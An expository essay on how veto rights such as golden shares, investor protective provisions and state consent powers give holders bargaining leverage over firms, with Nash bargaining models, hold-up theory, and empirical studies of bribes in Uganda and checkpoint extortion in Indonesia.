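# How a Veto Right over a Firm Becomes Leverage to Extract Concessions

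## The difference between a right to refuse and a right to direct

Many companies cannot merge, borrow heavily, issue new kinds of shares or shut a plant without approval from someone outside management, such as an investor, a bank or a government. The right to block an act on an agreed list by refusing approval is called a *veto right*, or consent right. It does not include the power to order a different act, so its holder can block a merger but cannot tell the firm whom to merge with, what to build or whom to hire. Even so, holders sometimes end up deciding much of what a firm does.

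An early case is the takeover of Britoil, a Scottish oil producer that the British government had sold to private investors in the early 1980s while keeping one special share. After BP bought about 80 per cent of the ordinary shares, the government could have used its special share to obstruct BP, but it negotiated instead. In February 1988, according to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates in Parliament, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, Nigel Lawson, announced that BP had promised to raise North Sea exploration spending from about £200 million a year to at least £300 million by 1990, manage its Norwegian and Irish oil interests from Glasgow, and maintain the number of jobs in Glasgow and Aberdeen. In return, the government said that it did not intend to use the share while BP kept its promises. The share gave the government no right to set an exploration budget, but the government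 obtained a spending commitment by negotiating over whether it would use the share.

Britoil is not quite a pure example of a veto right. Lawson told MPs that the share would also let the government replace Britoil's whole board. That is an *affirmative right*, a right to make a firm do something, such as appoint a director, supply a product or adopt a policy. But Britoil's board had no authority over BP's Norwegian business or the research fellowships that BP agreed to endow, so even this stronger power cannot explain the whole bargain.

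### Who holds vetoes, and over what

Venture-capital deals usually contain both kinds of right, and NVCA's *Term Sheet* (2019), a template from the American trade association for venture investors, keeps them in separate clauses. Under one clause the investors elect a fixed number of directors. Under another, the "protective provisions", the company needs written consent from an agreed percentage of the investors' shares before it can:

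- wind itself up, merge, or sell substantially all its assets;
- change its charter (in some versions, only to the investors' disadvantage);
- create shares that rank ahead of theirs or equal to them;
- pay dividends or buy back shares, with some exceptions;
- borrow above an agreed ceiling;
- dispose of shares in a subsidiary, or change the size of the board.

An investor with this list can stop the company from borrowing $50 million. It cannot make the company borrow one dollar.

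Lenders get similar protection from covenants, which are promises a borrower makes in a loan agreement, such as not to take on more debt or sell major assets without the lender's consent. Creditors once relied on the capital that shareholders had paid in. NVCA's *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation* notes that they now negotiate covenants, security and guarantees.

States care about who owns a firm and where it operates. In Hansard (1996), a Treasury minister described the usual British special share, which barred anyone from holding more than 15 per cent of the company and required the government's written consent to lift that cap. Some special shares also covered the disposal of important assets, total foreign ownership or the nationality of the chief executive. None gave the government a vote at general meetings or, the minister said, a way to interfere in day-to-day business.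 Relocation and closure are more prominent on recent lists of decisions that need the state's consent.

Regulators often treat somebody who holds only vetoes as controlling the firm. Under eCFR's *§ 800.208 Control*, the American rule on foreign investment, control means the power to decide important matters by almost any means, including "a special share". In one of the rule's examples, a foreign company controls an American business after buying 9 per cent of it along with vetoes over important matters such as the dismissal of senior executives. In another, a foreign company buys a larger stake, 13 per cent, and appoints one of seven directors, but does not control the business because it has only standard minority protections. European merger law has a similar concept called "negative" sole control, which Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes as the position of the only shareholder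 able to veto a company's strategic decisions.

American judges are less united. In *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, J. Travis Laster, a judge on Delaware's main business court, sorts the case law into two schools. The functional school considers all sources of influence over the company's actions, including contracts, while the formal school asks who can control the board and discounts almost everything except stock. Laster finds the functional view in every comparable statute he surveyed, but he is a participant in this dispute, and Delaware recently amended its corporate law to define a controlling stockholder in formal terms. Under the formal view, a veto alone is not control.

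### Control without profit

A *golden share*, or special share, lets its holder veto a specified list of decisions, however small the share is. The holder is usually a state, and the share often carries no claim on profits. At the end of 2025, the engine maker Rolls-Royce had 8,443,808,552 ordinary shares and one special share of £1 with no voting rights, according to its *Voting Rights and Capital* (2026).

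This is possible because a share is a bundle of rights to dividends, votes and whatever remains after a liquidation, and company law mostly lets the parties allocate those rights separately. *One share, one vote?* (2005), by the consultancy Oxera, cited a survey of large European companies in which 35 per cent departed from the principle of one share, one vote. It also pointed out that the face value of a golden share is irrelevant, and that a government can have special rights without holding any share.

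A state can also take its veto from statute. A *golden power* lets it block a transaction, or set conditions on it, without owning any share in the firm. The term comes from Italy's version. Forbes Italia's *Golden power, non solo difesa ed energia* (2026) explains that companies in sectors covered by the Italian law must notify the government of certain deals, and that the government can attach conditions to them.

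The parties have sensible reasons for separating control from profit. A venture investor typically puts in a lot of money for less than half the company. *Why Do VCs Need Protective Provisions Anyway* (2016), by the law firm Reed Smith, describes vetoes as one of the best ways to limit the risk of that position. A government that privatises an industry wants the sale proceeds but may still worry about a foreign buyer.

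Separating the veto from a stake in the profits changes the holder's incentives. An investor with 20 per cent of a company bears about a fifth of any value that its refusal destroys. A state with a £1 share bears none of it as a shareholder. It may still lose tax revenue, jobs or goodwill, but a minister may weigh these less direct losses quite differently from an investor. Other things equal, a holder with no stake in the profits loses less by refusing, so it can refuse more often.

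### Golden shares from the 1980s to the 2020s

Margaret Thatcher's governments created the first well-known golden shares in Britain when they privatised state companies, and they presented several as temporary. The government took one in Amersham International when it privatised the company in February 1982. In Hansard (1988) the energy secretary described that share as protection against takeover while the company adjusted to the private sector, and gave it up. The 1984 Jaguar share let the government veto changes to a 15 per cent ownership cap and, according to Hansard (1986), would lapse at the end of 1990. By December 1987 the government held special shares in twelve companies, and the list in Hansard's *Golden Shares* includes British Telecom, British Gas and the airports operator BAA.

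Other European governments copied the device, often with broader powers. A 2004 survey that Oxera cites found special rights in 141 EU companies, even after many governments had begun to scale them back. Much of the pressure to do so came from courts. Between 2000 and 2013, the European Court of Justice issued 18 rulings on golden shares and let only two arrangements stand, according to *Golden Shares and New State Capitalism*, a briefing from the European Corporate Governance Institute.

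Britain redeemed its golden shares in the regional electricity companies in 1995. Within two years, Oxera reports, other companies had bought or merged with all but one of the twelve. This is some evidence that the ownership cap had kept buyers away, so the government had not needed to block a stream of bids.

ECGI attributes the revival in the 2020s to the energy shock after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, competition between the United States and China over technology, and a wider shift towards economic sovereignty. China took golden shares in the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent in 2023. Hult (2025) reports in *With his 'golden share' in U.S. Steel, Trump turns to a mechanism* that Britain took one in Royal Mail in 2025 as a condition of its sale to a Czech buyer. The United States took one in U.S. Steel the same year. The Australian shipbuilder Austal designed its own, giving the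 Australian government vetoes over its defence subsidiary, partly to protect against unwelcome buyers. Golden powers also spread, and 24 of the 27 EU states had laws for screening foreign investment by the end of 2024.

Caixin's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026) describes the newer golden shares as a move from approving deals in advance to supervising companies afterwards. This matters for leverage because a government that approves a merger can ask for something once, while a government with a permanent share can ask again whenever the firm wants to do something that needs its consent. Washington has also been buying ordinary equity, in 40 companies according to Klaassen's *The Invisible Hand Wasn’t Meant to Be Held by the State* (2026), but an ordinary stake brings a share of the profits and losses, which a golden share often does not.

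### Three routes from veto to influence

The holder of a veto can use it to influence what a firm does in three ways. It can sell its consent, block the firm's options until only one remains, or forbid the firm to stop something it is already doing.

The holder of a veto can offer to approve a decision, or to leave its right unused, in exchange for money or other concessions. In Britoil's case, the government could not simply have sold its share to BP, because only a minister or the Treasury Solicitor could hold it, as the energy secretary explained in Hansard (1990). BP instead promised drilling, offices and jobs, and the government kept the share for two more years as security for those promises.

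BP had already paid for its Britoil shares when it gave the promises, so it was in a weaker position than a buyer who could still walk away. Economists call it *hold-up* when one party uses another's dependence, after the other has committed resources, to demand better terms. Britoil is a mild example at most, since BP knew about the special share and bought anyway.

Critics thought the government got very little from the deal. John Smith, for the opposition, called it "window dressing" and said BP had correctly judged that ministers would not defend Britoil's independence. Another MP, Alex Salmond, argued that the promised exploration budget was below what the two companies had spent in 1985; Lawson replied that the oil price had collapsed since then. When the government gave up the share in July 1990, the energy minister told MPs that BP had met every assurance, with 87 wells planned for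 that year, up from 52 in 1988, and about 500 more jobs overall (Hansard 1990). The opposition objected that some of those wells were on acreage BP had since sold. A parliamentary committee was not convinced that BP had kept to the spirit of its promises on employment, and had recommended keeping the share for the time being. I would not credit the share with the whole increase in drilling, since nobody knows what BP would have drilled without it.

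A holder can also steer a firm without offering it anything, by blocking the alternatives to the option it prefers. Suppose a startup will run out of cash in six months and its managers see four options: issue shares that rank ahead of the existing investors, borrow above the ceiling, sell a subsidiary, or merge. Under the NVCA list, all four need consent from the same investors. If the investors refuse three, the managers will take the fourth, even though the decision is formally theirs.

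A veto holder can choose among the firm's options but cannot add one. Refusals can steer the firm only if it cannot carry on as before, which a profitable company can do, and only if the list of actions that need the holder's consent is complete. According to Business Law Today, special rights of preferred stock must be explicit and will not be presumed, so any gap in the list favours the company. For example, the NVCA list may not stop a startup from selling new shares that rank below the investors' own, if it can find a buyer.

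**Vetoing a stoppage.** The third route needs no bargain. Vetoing a merger or a closure leaves the firm operating as before. When the firm wants to close a steelworks, operating as before means running furnaces, buying ore and paying wages, so the veto amounts to an order to continue. The holder does not have to threaten anything or even reply to the firm's request for consent.

The British government held a right of this kind from 1983 to 2002, when the telecoms company Cable and Wireless needed its written consent to wind itself up voluntarily or dispose of material assets, according to Cable & Wireless Communications' *Privatisation History*. Hult reports that the U.S. Steel share lets the U.S. government block the transfer of production and jobs abroad.

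A veto over closure can force a firm to keep a site open, but it does not settle how much the firm invests in the site or how well it runs it, and managers who want to leave can let the site decline. A veto over *voluntary* winding up also does not by itself stop creditors from going to court to have an insolvent company wound up. The American foreign-investment rule distinguishes between kinds of veto. It treats a veto over selling all of a company's assets, or over a voluntary bankruptcy filing, as an ordinary minority protection and not control in itself. But it lists the closure or relocation of a production or research site among the important matters it uses to define control. Presumably this is because the first kind of veto protects an investor's money, while a veto over closing or moving a site affects how the business runs.

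A holder can also combine the routes. If the holder can veto the closure of a plant that loses money every month, the firm will pay for permission to close it.

### Why AI developers face the question repeatedly

A frontier AI developer, which trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, needs consent from others more often than most firms do. It spends heavily on chips and data centres before it earns revenue, so it returns to outside investors repeatedly, and it needs government approval for some of its construction and deals. A firm can most easily refuse a veto holder's demands when it needs nothing from that holder. *The Battery Startup That Turned Down Secretary Lutnick’s Federal Takeover Attempt* (DeHaven, 2026) describes how Pure Lithium could refuse a federal demand for control, and adds that refusing is harder when the government controls a permit the company needs or money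 the government has promised it. The state could also become a shareholder under proposals for public stakes in AI companies, which *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) examines. By the time a developer next needs consent, it has usually spent the money from its last funding round on equipment and training runs, and it cannot reverse that spending.

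## What a right to refuse is worth in a bargain

Suppose a merger would leave a firm $10 million better off, but one investor can veto it. The merger would cost that investor $2 million, perhaps because its shares would rank lower in the combined company. Any payment to the investor between $2 million and $10 million would leave both sides better off than no merger. Both therefore have good reason to agree on a payment in that range, but the veto clause does not determine the amount.

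### The price of consent

Economists often fill the gap with a rule that the mathematician John Nash published in 1950 and that later writers extended to sides of unequal strength. It uses four quantities:

- V, the firm's gain from the blocked act over its best alternative that needs no consent;
- c, what consenting costs the holder of the veto;
- t, the payment for consent;
- β, the holder's bargaining weight, from 0 to 1.

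If the two sides agree, the firm gains V − t and the holder gains t − c. If they do not, each gets its *fallback*, which is whatever it has without an agreement. V and c already measure changes from the fallback, so the fallback itself counts as zero. Nash's rule picks the payment that makes

(t − c)^β × (V − t)^(1 − β)

as large as possible. At the maximum, β(V − t) = (1 − β)(t − c), and solving for t gives

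t = βV + (1 − β)c.

This holds whenever V exceeds c. With V = 10, c = 2 and β = ½, consent costs 6.

The formula can be rewritten as t = c + β(V − c), which shows that the holder recovers its cost and then takes a fraction β of the remaining gain. In the example, 2 of the 6 compensates the investor for a real loss, the kind the veto exists to prevent. The other 4 doesn't compensate for any loss. It comes from leverage, because the firm cannot merge without the investor's permission. If c is larger than V, the merger would cost the holder more than the firm would gain, so no payment can satisfy both sides and the veto stops the merger.

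Outsiders rarely know c, and the holder has a reason to exaggerate it. If the investor convinces the firm that the merger would cost it 6, the price rises to 8, and most of the payment now looks like compensation. A government that cites national security may find this easier still, since it can keep its evidence secret. (Payment here means cash. A holder that wants jobs or access to a product changes the sums, though the logic is similar.)

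Now suppose the firm has a second option, a joint venture worth $7 million that needs nobody's consent. The merger is still worth 10, but the firm's gain over its best alternative is only 3, so V = 3 and the price of consent falls to 2.5. The firm never enters the joint venture, but having the option saves it 3.5. That saving comes entirely out of the holder's leverage, which drops from 4 to 0.5, while the compensation stays at 2. If the joint venture were worth more than 8, V would fall below c and the firm would choose the joint venture over the merger.

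Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky pointed out in 1986 that the formula suits a fallback that a party enjoys while the talks continue, such as the income from carrying on as before. An option that the firm can take only by ending the talks affects the price only if it is worth more than what the firm would get by staying. Without the joint venture, the firm pays 6 and keeps 4. A joint venture worth 3 therefore leaves the price at 6, although the simple formula would have cut it to 4.5. If the joint venture is worth 7, the holder must lower its price to 3 to keep the firm from leaving. So the formula probably overstates how much a mediocre substitute helps the firm.

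### Deadlines, delay and take-it-or-leave-it offers

So far β = ½ is only an assumption. The parameter β represents every advantage that V and c leave out, and two of the most important are the order of offers and the losses from waiting.

Suppose the merger financing expires at midnight and there is time for one more offer. If the holder makes it, the holder can ask for slightly less than 10 (β = 1), and the firm will do better by accepting than by losing the merger. If the firm makes it, the firm can propose slightly more than 2 (β = 0). The price therefore depends on who makes the last offer, even though the merger is the same in both cases.

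Most negotiations have no agreed last offer. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model covers this case, with two sides who alternate offers for as long as they like and lose something with every round. Each side compares accepting the current offer with refusing it and making its own next time, after some of the value has gone. Rubinstein proved that only one division survives this comparison on both sides, and that the sides agree on it immediately. The more patient side gets more. When offers follow each other quickly, the holder's weight is approximately

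β = (firm's cost of delay) ÷ (firm's cost of delay + holder's cost of delay),

where each cost is the percentage of its value that a side loses per month. If the firm loses 3 per cent a month and the holder 1 per cent, β is ¾ and consent costs 8. Swap the two rates and it costs 4.

A veto holder that can wait has a large advantage over a startup with six months of cash left. A government may also be patient, since it does not run out of money while it reviews a deal, though a minister facing an election may be in more of a hurry than the firm. The model assumes that each side knows what the other loses by waiting, so they agree without haggling. Real negotiators do not know this, and a holder may delay its answer for months partly to find out how badly the firm needs one.

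In Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal's 1978 model, by contrast, a public agency puts a single spending proposal to voters, who can approve it or fall back on a fixed budget. Suppose a typical voter wants to spend 100 and dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount. The agency can then win approval for almost 140 if rejection means a budget of 60, and for almost 170 if rejection means 30. The veto protects voters from anything worse than the fallback but gets them nothing more. Likewise, in the merger example, a firm that can make one final offer pays 2, and the holder's leverage is zero.

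When a company needs its investors' consent under a list like the NVCA's, it drafts the proposal and the investors answer it, which looks like Romer and Rosenthal's setting. But the investors can reply with their own terms, and the company usually cannot commit to never improving its offer. Italy's golden power goes further, since each condition the government attaches to a deal is a counter-offer. I therefore expect β to be above zero in most of the cases that matter here, though a firm can lower it by credibly making an offer final. For instance, it could sign a merger agreement that caps what it may pay for approvals and lapses on a fixed date.

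All of this also assumes that the holder would refuse if the firm did not pay. Whether that threat is credible is a separate question.

### A holder that shares the profits

The bargaining formula can also show how much less a veto holder can demand for its consent if it shares in the firm's profits, as a venture investor does but a state with a £1 special share does not.

Let the holder own a fraction s of the firm. If the deal goes through, the firm gains V − t, and the holder receives s of that as an owner. It also receives the payment t and bears the cost c. Altogether the holder gains sV + (1 − s)t − c, while the other shareholders gain (1 − s)(V − t). The total is still V − c, and the holder's bargaining weight still entitles it to a fraction β. Setting the holder's gain equal to β(V − c) gives

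t = [βV + (1 − β)c − sV] ÷ (1 − s).

With the earlier numbers, the payment is 6 when the holder has no stake, 5 when it owns 20 per cent, and zero when it owns 60 per cent. Above 60 per cent the formula gives a negative payment, so in practice the holder consents without asking for anything.

The holder of a share that carries no right to profits therefore has reason to demand the largest separate payment. But the holder ends up 4 ahead in all three cases, because a profit stake changes how it collects its gain, not how much it gains. An investor with 20 per cent receives a payment of 5, bears 1 of that as an owner, and gets 2 from the merger, which covers its cost of 2. Even this investor demands a sizeable payment, so a modest stake is a weak protection against leverage.

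Taxation can give a state a hidden stake in the firm. A government that taxes profits at 25 per cent would lose a quarter of the firm's gain by refusing, much like a shareholder with s = 0.25, and the formula then gives a price of about 4.7. This applies only if the official who decides cares about the revenue. A defence ministry that wants something from the firm may not, since another department collects the tax.

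### More than one veto

Large deals often need consent from several parties, and the price of each consent then depends on the others. We can show this by no longer assuming that the holder knows what the deal is worth. Instead, only the firm knows the deal's value, V, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, and consenting costs the holders nothing. Each holder names a price in advance, and the firm goes ahead if V exceeds the total.

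A single holder that asks for p sells its consent with probability 1 − p/10, so its average income is p(1 − p/10). This is highest at p = 5, where half the deals go through. If two holders set their prices separately, each chooses p to maximise p(1 − (p + q)/10), taking the other's price q as given. The best reply is p = (10 − q)/2, so when both follow it, each asks for 3.33. The two prices total 6.67, and only a third of the deals go through.

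| Separate holders | Each asks | Firm pays in total | Deals that pass | Holders' average income, combined | Firm's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 1/2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 1/3 | 2.22 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 1/5 | 1.60 | 0.20 |

The two holders together earn less than one would. When either raises its price, both lose some deals, but each considers only its own loss. If they could agree on a joint price, they would ask for 5 in total, and they and the firm would be better off.

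The NVCA template includes a version of this remedy. It pools the investors' consent, so twenty investors may in effect hold one veto. The problem returns when each class of shares has its own veto, or when several governments review the same merger and none can consent on behalf of the others.

Order also matters if the firm bargains with the holders one after another. Suppose there are two holders, everyone knows the deal is worth 10, β = ½, and there is no cost of consent. The last holder bargains over the full 10 and gets 5. The earlier holder knows the firm will have to pay that 5 later, which leaves only 5 to divide, so the earlier holder gets 2.5. A party that can arrange to approve last therefore does better than one with the same legal right that approves earlier.

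### Projects that never start

Except when a posted price prevents a deal, the veto in the examples so far only transfers money. The firm pays the investor 6, and the merger still happens. Hold-up can do more damage, because the firm may foresee the demand and never make the investment.

Suppose the firm must spend 5 on engineering work that has no other use before it can ask for consent. The project is still worth doing, since 10 − 2 − 5 leaves 3. But the firm can't recover the 5 by the time it asks, so the price of consent is still 6. The firm keeps 4 of the 10 after paying for consent, which is 1 less than it spent on engineering. If it foresees this loss, it declines the project.

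The holder also loses, because it gets nothing instead of the 4 it would have gained. Both sides would prefer to agree on the price before the firm spends anything. Splitting the joint gain of 3 equally would mean a payment of 3.5 and leave each side 1.5 better off.

Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian explained the danger in 1978 by asking what an asset would earn in its next best use. If the firm can resell its engineering work for 3, walking away gives it 3. V falls to 7 and the price of consent falls to 4.5, so the firm ends up 0.5 ahead and proceeds. A firm can therefore spend a lot in advance and still be fairly safe if it can recover most of the money elsewhere. An AI developer can resell some of its chips, but it cannot recover what it spent on electricity for a training run.

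Oliver Williamson stressed how a firm's circumstances change over time. At the start, the firm may have many investors or countries to choose from, and competition among them keeps their terms reasonable. Once it has built for one of them, switching is expensive, and a clause that looked harmless becomes costly.

The parties cannot always fix the price in the original contract because, as Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) observe, no contract covers every future event. Someone must have the right to decide in the cases the contract omits, and whoever has that right can use it to bargain. In their models the later bargaining goes smoothly, and the damage comes entirely from people investing less because they expect to share the returns. They conclude that control should tend to go to the party whose investment matters most. Governments have a further difficulty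 because ministers often cannot bind their successors to a price, even when they can write one down.

In the example, the firm invests only if its share of the 8 exceeds the 5 it spends, which requires β below ⅜. Giving the veto holder a profit stake can also make the investment worthwhile, provided the holder pays its part of the cost. A holder with 20 per cent would pay 1 of the 5, leaving the other shareholders to pay 4 and receive 4, so they break even. If the holder has 30 per cent, they pay 3.5 and receive 4, and the project goes ahead. A state that has a golden share but no money in the project does not reduce the firm's cost in this way.

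### Ugandan firms and the size of their bribes

Firms and investors seldom publish what was given in return for consent, so direct tests of the formula are rare. Economists have better data on bribes. An official who can withhold a licence has a right to refuse, and a bribe pays the official not to use it. The comparison is imperfect, since bribery is a crime and the money goes to an individual, but we can use it to check whether the price changes with V and with the fallback.

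*Who Must Pay Bribes and How Much?* (Svensson 2003) uses a survey in which Ugandan firms reported how much they paid in bribes. Some firms reported paying none, and the amounts varied a lot among firms that faced similar rules and policies, which a fixed fee for a permit cannot explain. Svensson explains the pattern by combining the officials' control over a firm's business with each side's bargaining strength. Among the firms that did pay, he attributes much of the variation to a firm's "ability to pay" and its "refusal power". Ability to pay corresponds roughly to V, and refusal power to the firm's fallback. According to the World Bank's summary of an earlier version of the paper, the more a firm can pay, the more it has to pay.

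This fits the formula well, but the study compares different firms at one time, so the direction of cause is uncertain. Profitable firms may attract larger demands, or bribes may buy favours that make firms profitable. The firms also reported the figures themselves, which could distort them a great deal. In Indonesia, truck drivers reported in interviews more than twice the bribes that observers had recorded on similar trips.

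Some related evidence on investment comes from *Are Corruption and Taxation Really Harmful to Growth?*, which also used Ugandan firms' estimates of their bribes, for 1995 to 1997. It found that a bribery rate one percentage point higher was associated with firm growth three percentage points lower, an association about three times as strong as for taxes. The study compared average bribery across industries and locations, partly because a firm's own growth may affect the bribes it pays. The result is consistent with hold-up, though an industry or location with heavy bribery may have other problems that slow its firms' growth.

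A bribe might do more harm than a tax of the same size partly because it buys an unreliable promise. *Eight Questions about Corruption* (Svensson 2005) points out that no court will enforce the bargain, and the official can demand another payment for the same service. An investor's written consent is normally enforceable, but a minister's informal assurance that a golden share will stay unused may be closer to the promise a bribe buys.

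### Checkpoints on the road to Medan

Olken and Barron's (2009) study of Indonesian truckers, *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, comes closer to an experiment. Surveyors posing as drivers' assistants rode along on 304 trips to and from the province of Aceh between November 2005 and July 2006. They recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments to police, soldiers and weigh-station attendants, which came to about $40 a trip, or 13 per cent of the trip's cost.

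A truck has to pass every checkpoint to deliver its load, so the officers at each one hold something like a separate veto. In the Indonesian province of Aceh, many checkpoints closed for a reason unrelated to trucking. After a peace agreement ended the civil war there, the government withdrew 31,690 soldiers and police, which left many checkpoints without staff. On the Aceh stretch of the road from Meulaboh to Medan, the average number of checkpoints fell from about 31 in the first two months of the study to 2.5 in the last two. The same road continues through the province of North Sumatra, where the government withdrew nobody and the number of checkpoints hardly changed. Olken and Barron could compare the two provinces to see how officers at the remaining checkpoints behaved when others closed.

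Those running the remaining checkpoints raised their prices. For every 10 per cent fall in the number of checkpoints a driver could expect on the whole route, the average bribe in North Sumatra rose by roughly 5 to 8 per cent. In the table above, too, a single holder asks for more than each of two holders does. Olken and Barron calculate that closing 80 per cent of the checkpoints cut the total drivers paid at checkpoints by only 51 per cent, because the price rises offset more than a third of the potential saving.

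The calculation is less certain than the price rise itself. The 80 per cent comes from comparing an average of 18 checkpoints after the withdrawal with 90 before it, and the 90 comes from early interviews. Olken and Barron warn that drivers usually cannot remember how many checkpoints they passed. Recovery from the 2004 tsunami may also have changed demand for transport differently on the two roads in the study. To address this possibility, Olken and Barron compared districts along the same trip and found that payments within a district responded to the number of checkpoints there.

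If one commander had set the prices at every checkpoint, the total collected along the route would have stayed the same when checkpoints closed, and each remaining checkpoint would have charged proportionally more. Most of the estimates for North Sumatra could not rule this out, but the comparison of districts gave better evidence that officers set prices independently. A district with 10 per cent fewer checkpoints collected about 6 or 7 per cent less, whereas a district commander keeping the total fixed would have collected as much as before. A second statistical method gave much less precise estimates.

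The study also has evidence on what determines β. Drivers paid about 17 per cent more when an officer at the checkpoint had a visible gun, and about 5 per cent more for each additional officer. Guns and officers at the next checkpoint did not affect the current payment, so these effects probably reflect bargaining strength rather than a generally dangerous stretch of road. Trucks with valuable cargo paid more, as Svensson's findings suggest.

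On the Meulaboh road, prices rose by about 16 per cent from the start of a trip to its end, which supports the prediction that the last party to consent gets the most. The surveyors rode in both directions, so Olken and Barron could compare what the same checkpoint charged when it came early in a trip and when it came late. Prices on the other road, from Banda Aceh, followed no clear pattern. That road runs through several cities where a truck might stop, so an officer there could not tell how much of the journey remained.

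**How small β can be.** Taking the bargaining model literally, Olken and Barron estimated from the Meulaboh prices that each officer's bargaining weight was only 0.005. With V = 10 and no cost of consent, that weight implies a price of 0.05, compared with 5 when β = ½. They describe this as a puzzle. One possible explanation, which they raise in a different context, is that high bribes would cause a political backlash and close all the checkpoints. Publicity did seem to matter. When they released early results in April 2006, the Acehnese press covered them heavily, and about two weeks later the number of checkpoints in Aceh fell by more than a quarter. Armed men who could stop a truck on an empty road usually settled for about a dollar or a packet or two of cigarettes, so a veto does not always capture half the gain.

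The trucking firms volunteered for the study, so the results may not describe every truck on these roads. The larger problem here is that an officer could do more than refuse. Drivers who offered too little reported beatings, and an officer could also write a ticket that cost a driver several days of work. A driver who didn't reach a deal therefore risked more than an undelivered load, whereas an investor who declines to approve a merger can make no comparable threat. The study is good evidence on how several demands interact and on bargaining under pressure, but it provides little evidence on the size of payments under a contractual veto.

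### Do golden shares make companies cheaper?

If a state can charge for its consent, investors should expect to lose part of the firm's future gains and should pay less for its shares. Oxera's *Special rights of public authorities in privatised EU companies* (2018) also predicts a discount, because special rights that keep takeover bidders away deprive shareholders of the large premium over the market price that bidders usually pay.

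Bortolotti and Faccio (2006), in *Reluctant privatization*, looked for such a discount in 141 companies that governments in developed economies had privatised before 1997. They matched each with a private company of similar size, preferably from the same country and industry, and compared the two companies' ratios of stock-market value to book value of equity from 1996 to 2000. The privatised companies had lower ratios than their matches, but the gap narrowed over time. Golden shares made no significant difference. Companies where the state held more of the votes tended to be valued closer to their private matches, the opposite of what Bortolotti and Faccio had expected.

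The result counts against the idea that golden shares regularly drain large sums from firms, but it does not rule out smaller sums, since a sample of 141 can easily be too small to detect a modest discount. The variable for special powers also combines rights to veto acquisitions with affirmative rights to appoint directors. And a rarely used veto over a takeover might cost shareholders little on average, even if consent would be expensive when a bidder appeared.

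Profit stakes might explain why state ownership looked better than expected, since the formula predicts smaller separate demands from a state that owns more of the firm. Bortolotti and Faccio favour another explanation, government rescues. They found that seven of the 49 firms that stayed under state control (14.29 per cent) received a bailout during the period, against six of the 92 others (6.52 per cent). So few cases give little support to a general explanation, but they do show that a state with influence over a firm may put money in as well as extract concessions.

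*Government Control of Privatized Firms* (2008), a later article by Bortolotti and Faccio, examines where governments keep control and leaves out this test of value. At the end of 2000, a government was the largest shareholder or held a golden share in 62.4 per cent of the 141 companies. Golden shares appeared in 62.5 per cent of the 104 companies whose privatisation prospectuses were available, and were more common in countries with an English legal tradition. In Britain, 85 per cent of the sampled companies had one, while the government held less than 10 per cent of the votes in every company.

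Britain therefore came close to having a veto with almost no share in the profits, the case where the formula predicts the largest separate demands. It would be the natural place to look for a discount, but so many of the British companies had golden shares that few without them are left for comparison.

The 2008 article also complicates the earlier finding about state ownership. In its regressions, companies with higher market values and profits tended to have less state voting power a year later. Governments may have sold larger stakes in their best companies, or private control may have improved those companies. Bortolotti and Faccio warn against inferring causes from these figures, and the same caution applies to the 2006 result. Neither paper records what a government demanded in return for a particular consent, so neither can provide a value for t or β.

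## How unrelated demands become the price of consent

The bargaining formula assumes that a firm pays money for consent, but most officials cannot accept money. A regulator who took a cheque for approving a merger would be committing a crime, and even a payment to the treasury usually needs a law that authorises it. An official can, however, approve the merger after the firm promises to keep a factory open, build rural broadband or change how it hires. *Linkage*, which means making consent on one matter depend on a concession in another, lets an official obtain changes in the firm's conduct instead of money.

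Unlike a cash payment, a promise about how the firm will behave can cost the firm more than it is worth to the recipient. If the firm pays $6 million, the recipient gains $6 million. But a promise to keep a loss-making factory open might cost the firm $9 million and be worth only $3 million to the minister who asked for it.

### Concessions that cost more than they are worth

Let k be what the concession costs the firm and b what it is worth to the veto holder. As before, V is the firm's gain from the blocked act and c is the holder's cost of consenting. The firm ends up with V − k, so it accepts if k is no larger than V. The holder ends up with b − c, so it consents if b is at least c. Neither condition requires b to be larger than k.

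Suppose that in the merger V = 10 and c = 2, and that the holder demands the factory promise in return for consent, with k = 9 and b = 3. Each side gains 1, so they can agree, and their joint gain is 2. If the holder had consented without asking for anything, the firm would have gained 10 and the holder would have lost 2, for a joint gain of 8. The difference of 6 is k − b, the amount by which the firm's loss from the promise exceeds the holder's gain from it. Both sides would prefer a cash payment of 6, which would give each a gain of 4, but the law forbids it.

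The firm and the holder may still find something better than the factory. Suppose the firm could train apprentices instead, at a cost of 2, and the holder values this at 2.8. A holder that can make one take-it-or-leave-it demand will still ask for the factory, because it values the factory at 3. The firm then loses an extra 7 for the holder to gain an extra 0.2. In a more balanced negotiation, the firm would push for the apprentices. Under Nash's rule, the two sides choose the factory only if the holder's bargaining weight β is above about 0.9. Large waste therefore requires either a holder that can nearly dictate terms or a shortage of cheaper concessions that the holder wants.

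The firm also knows k better than the holder does and has a reason to exaggerate it. Ideally, the firm would concede something that looks expensive but that it already planned to do. Then k is close to zero, and the official may still get a good headline.

So far, b and c have fallen on the same holder. In a government, the official who decides may enjoy most of b while the public bears most of c. Suppose a merger would gain the firm 10 but cost consumers 12 in higher prices, and the official, who will have left office by then, counts only 1 of that 12. A concession worth 3 to the official is then enough to win consent, so linkage lets through the kind of deal the veto was supposed to stop. The concession itself may also harm employees, customers or viewers, and k excludes their losses because it includes only the firm's.

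### Cures, policy conditions and personal favours

Conditions can be sorted by purpose. A *cure* reduces the harm the official is supposed to review. A *policy condition* serves some other public aim, such as bringing jobs home from abroad. A *personal favour* gives officials, or the politicians they answer to, a benefit such as money, publicity or friendly news coverage.

In March 2026, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecoms, accepted a fairly clear cure. Nexstar, a television company, wanted to buy stations from its rival TEGNA and needed waivers of the FCC's ownership limits in 23 local markets. According to the FCC (2026), Nexstar promised to sell six stations in six markets. Selling a station directly reduces the buyer's hold on that local market. Six sales may still be too few. Commissioner Anna Gomez predicted fewer voices, less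 competition and higher bills in a statement published by the FCC, but that dispute is about whether the cure was large enough.

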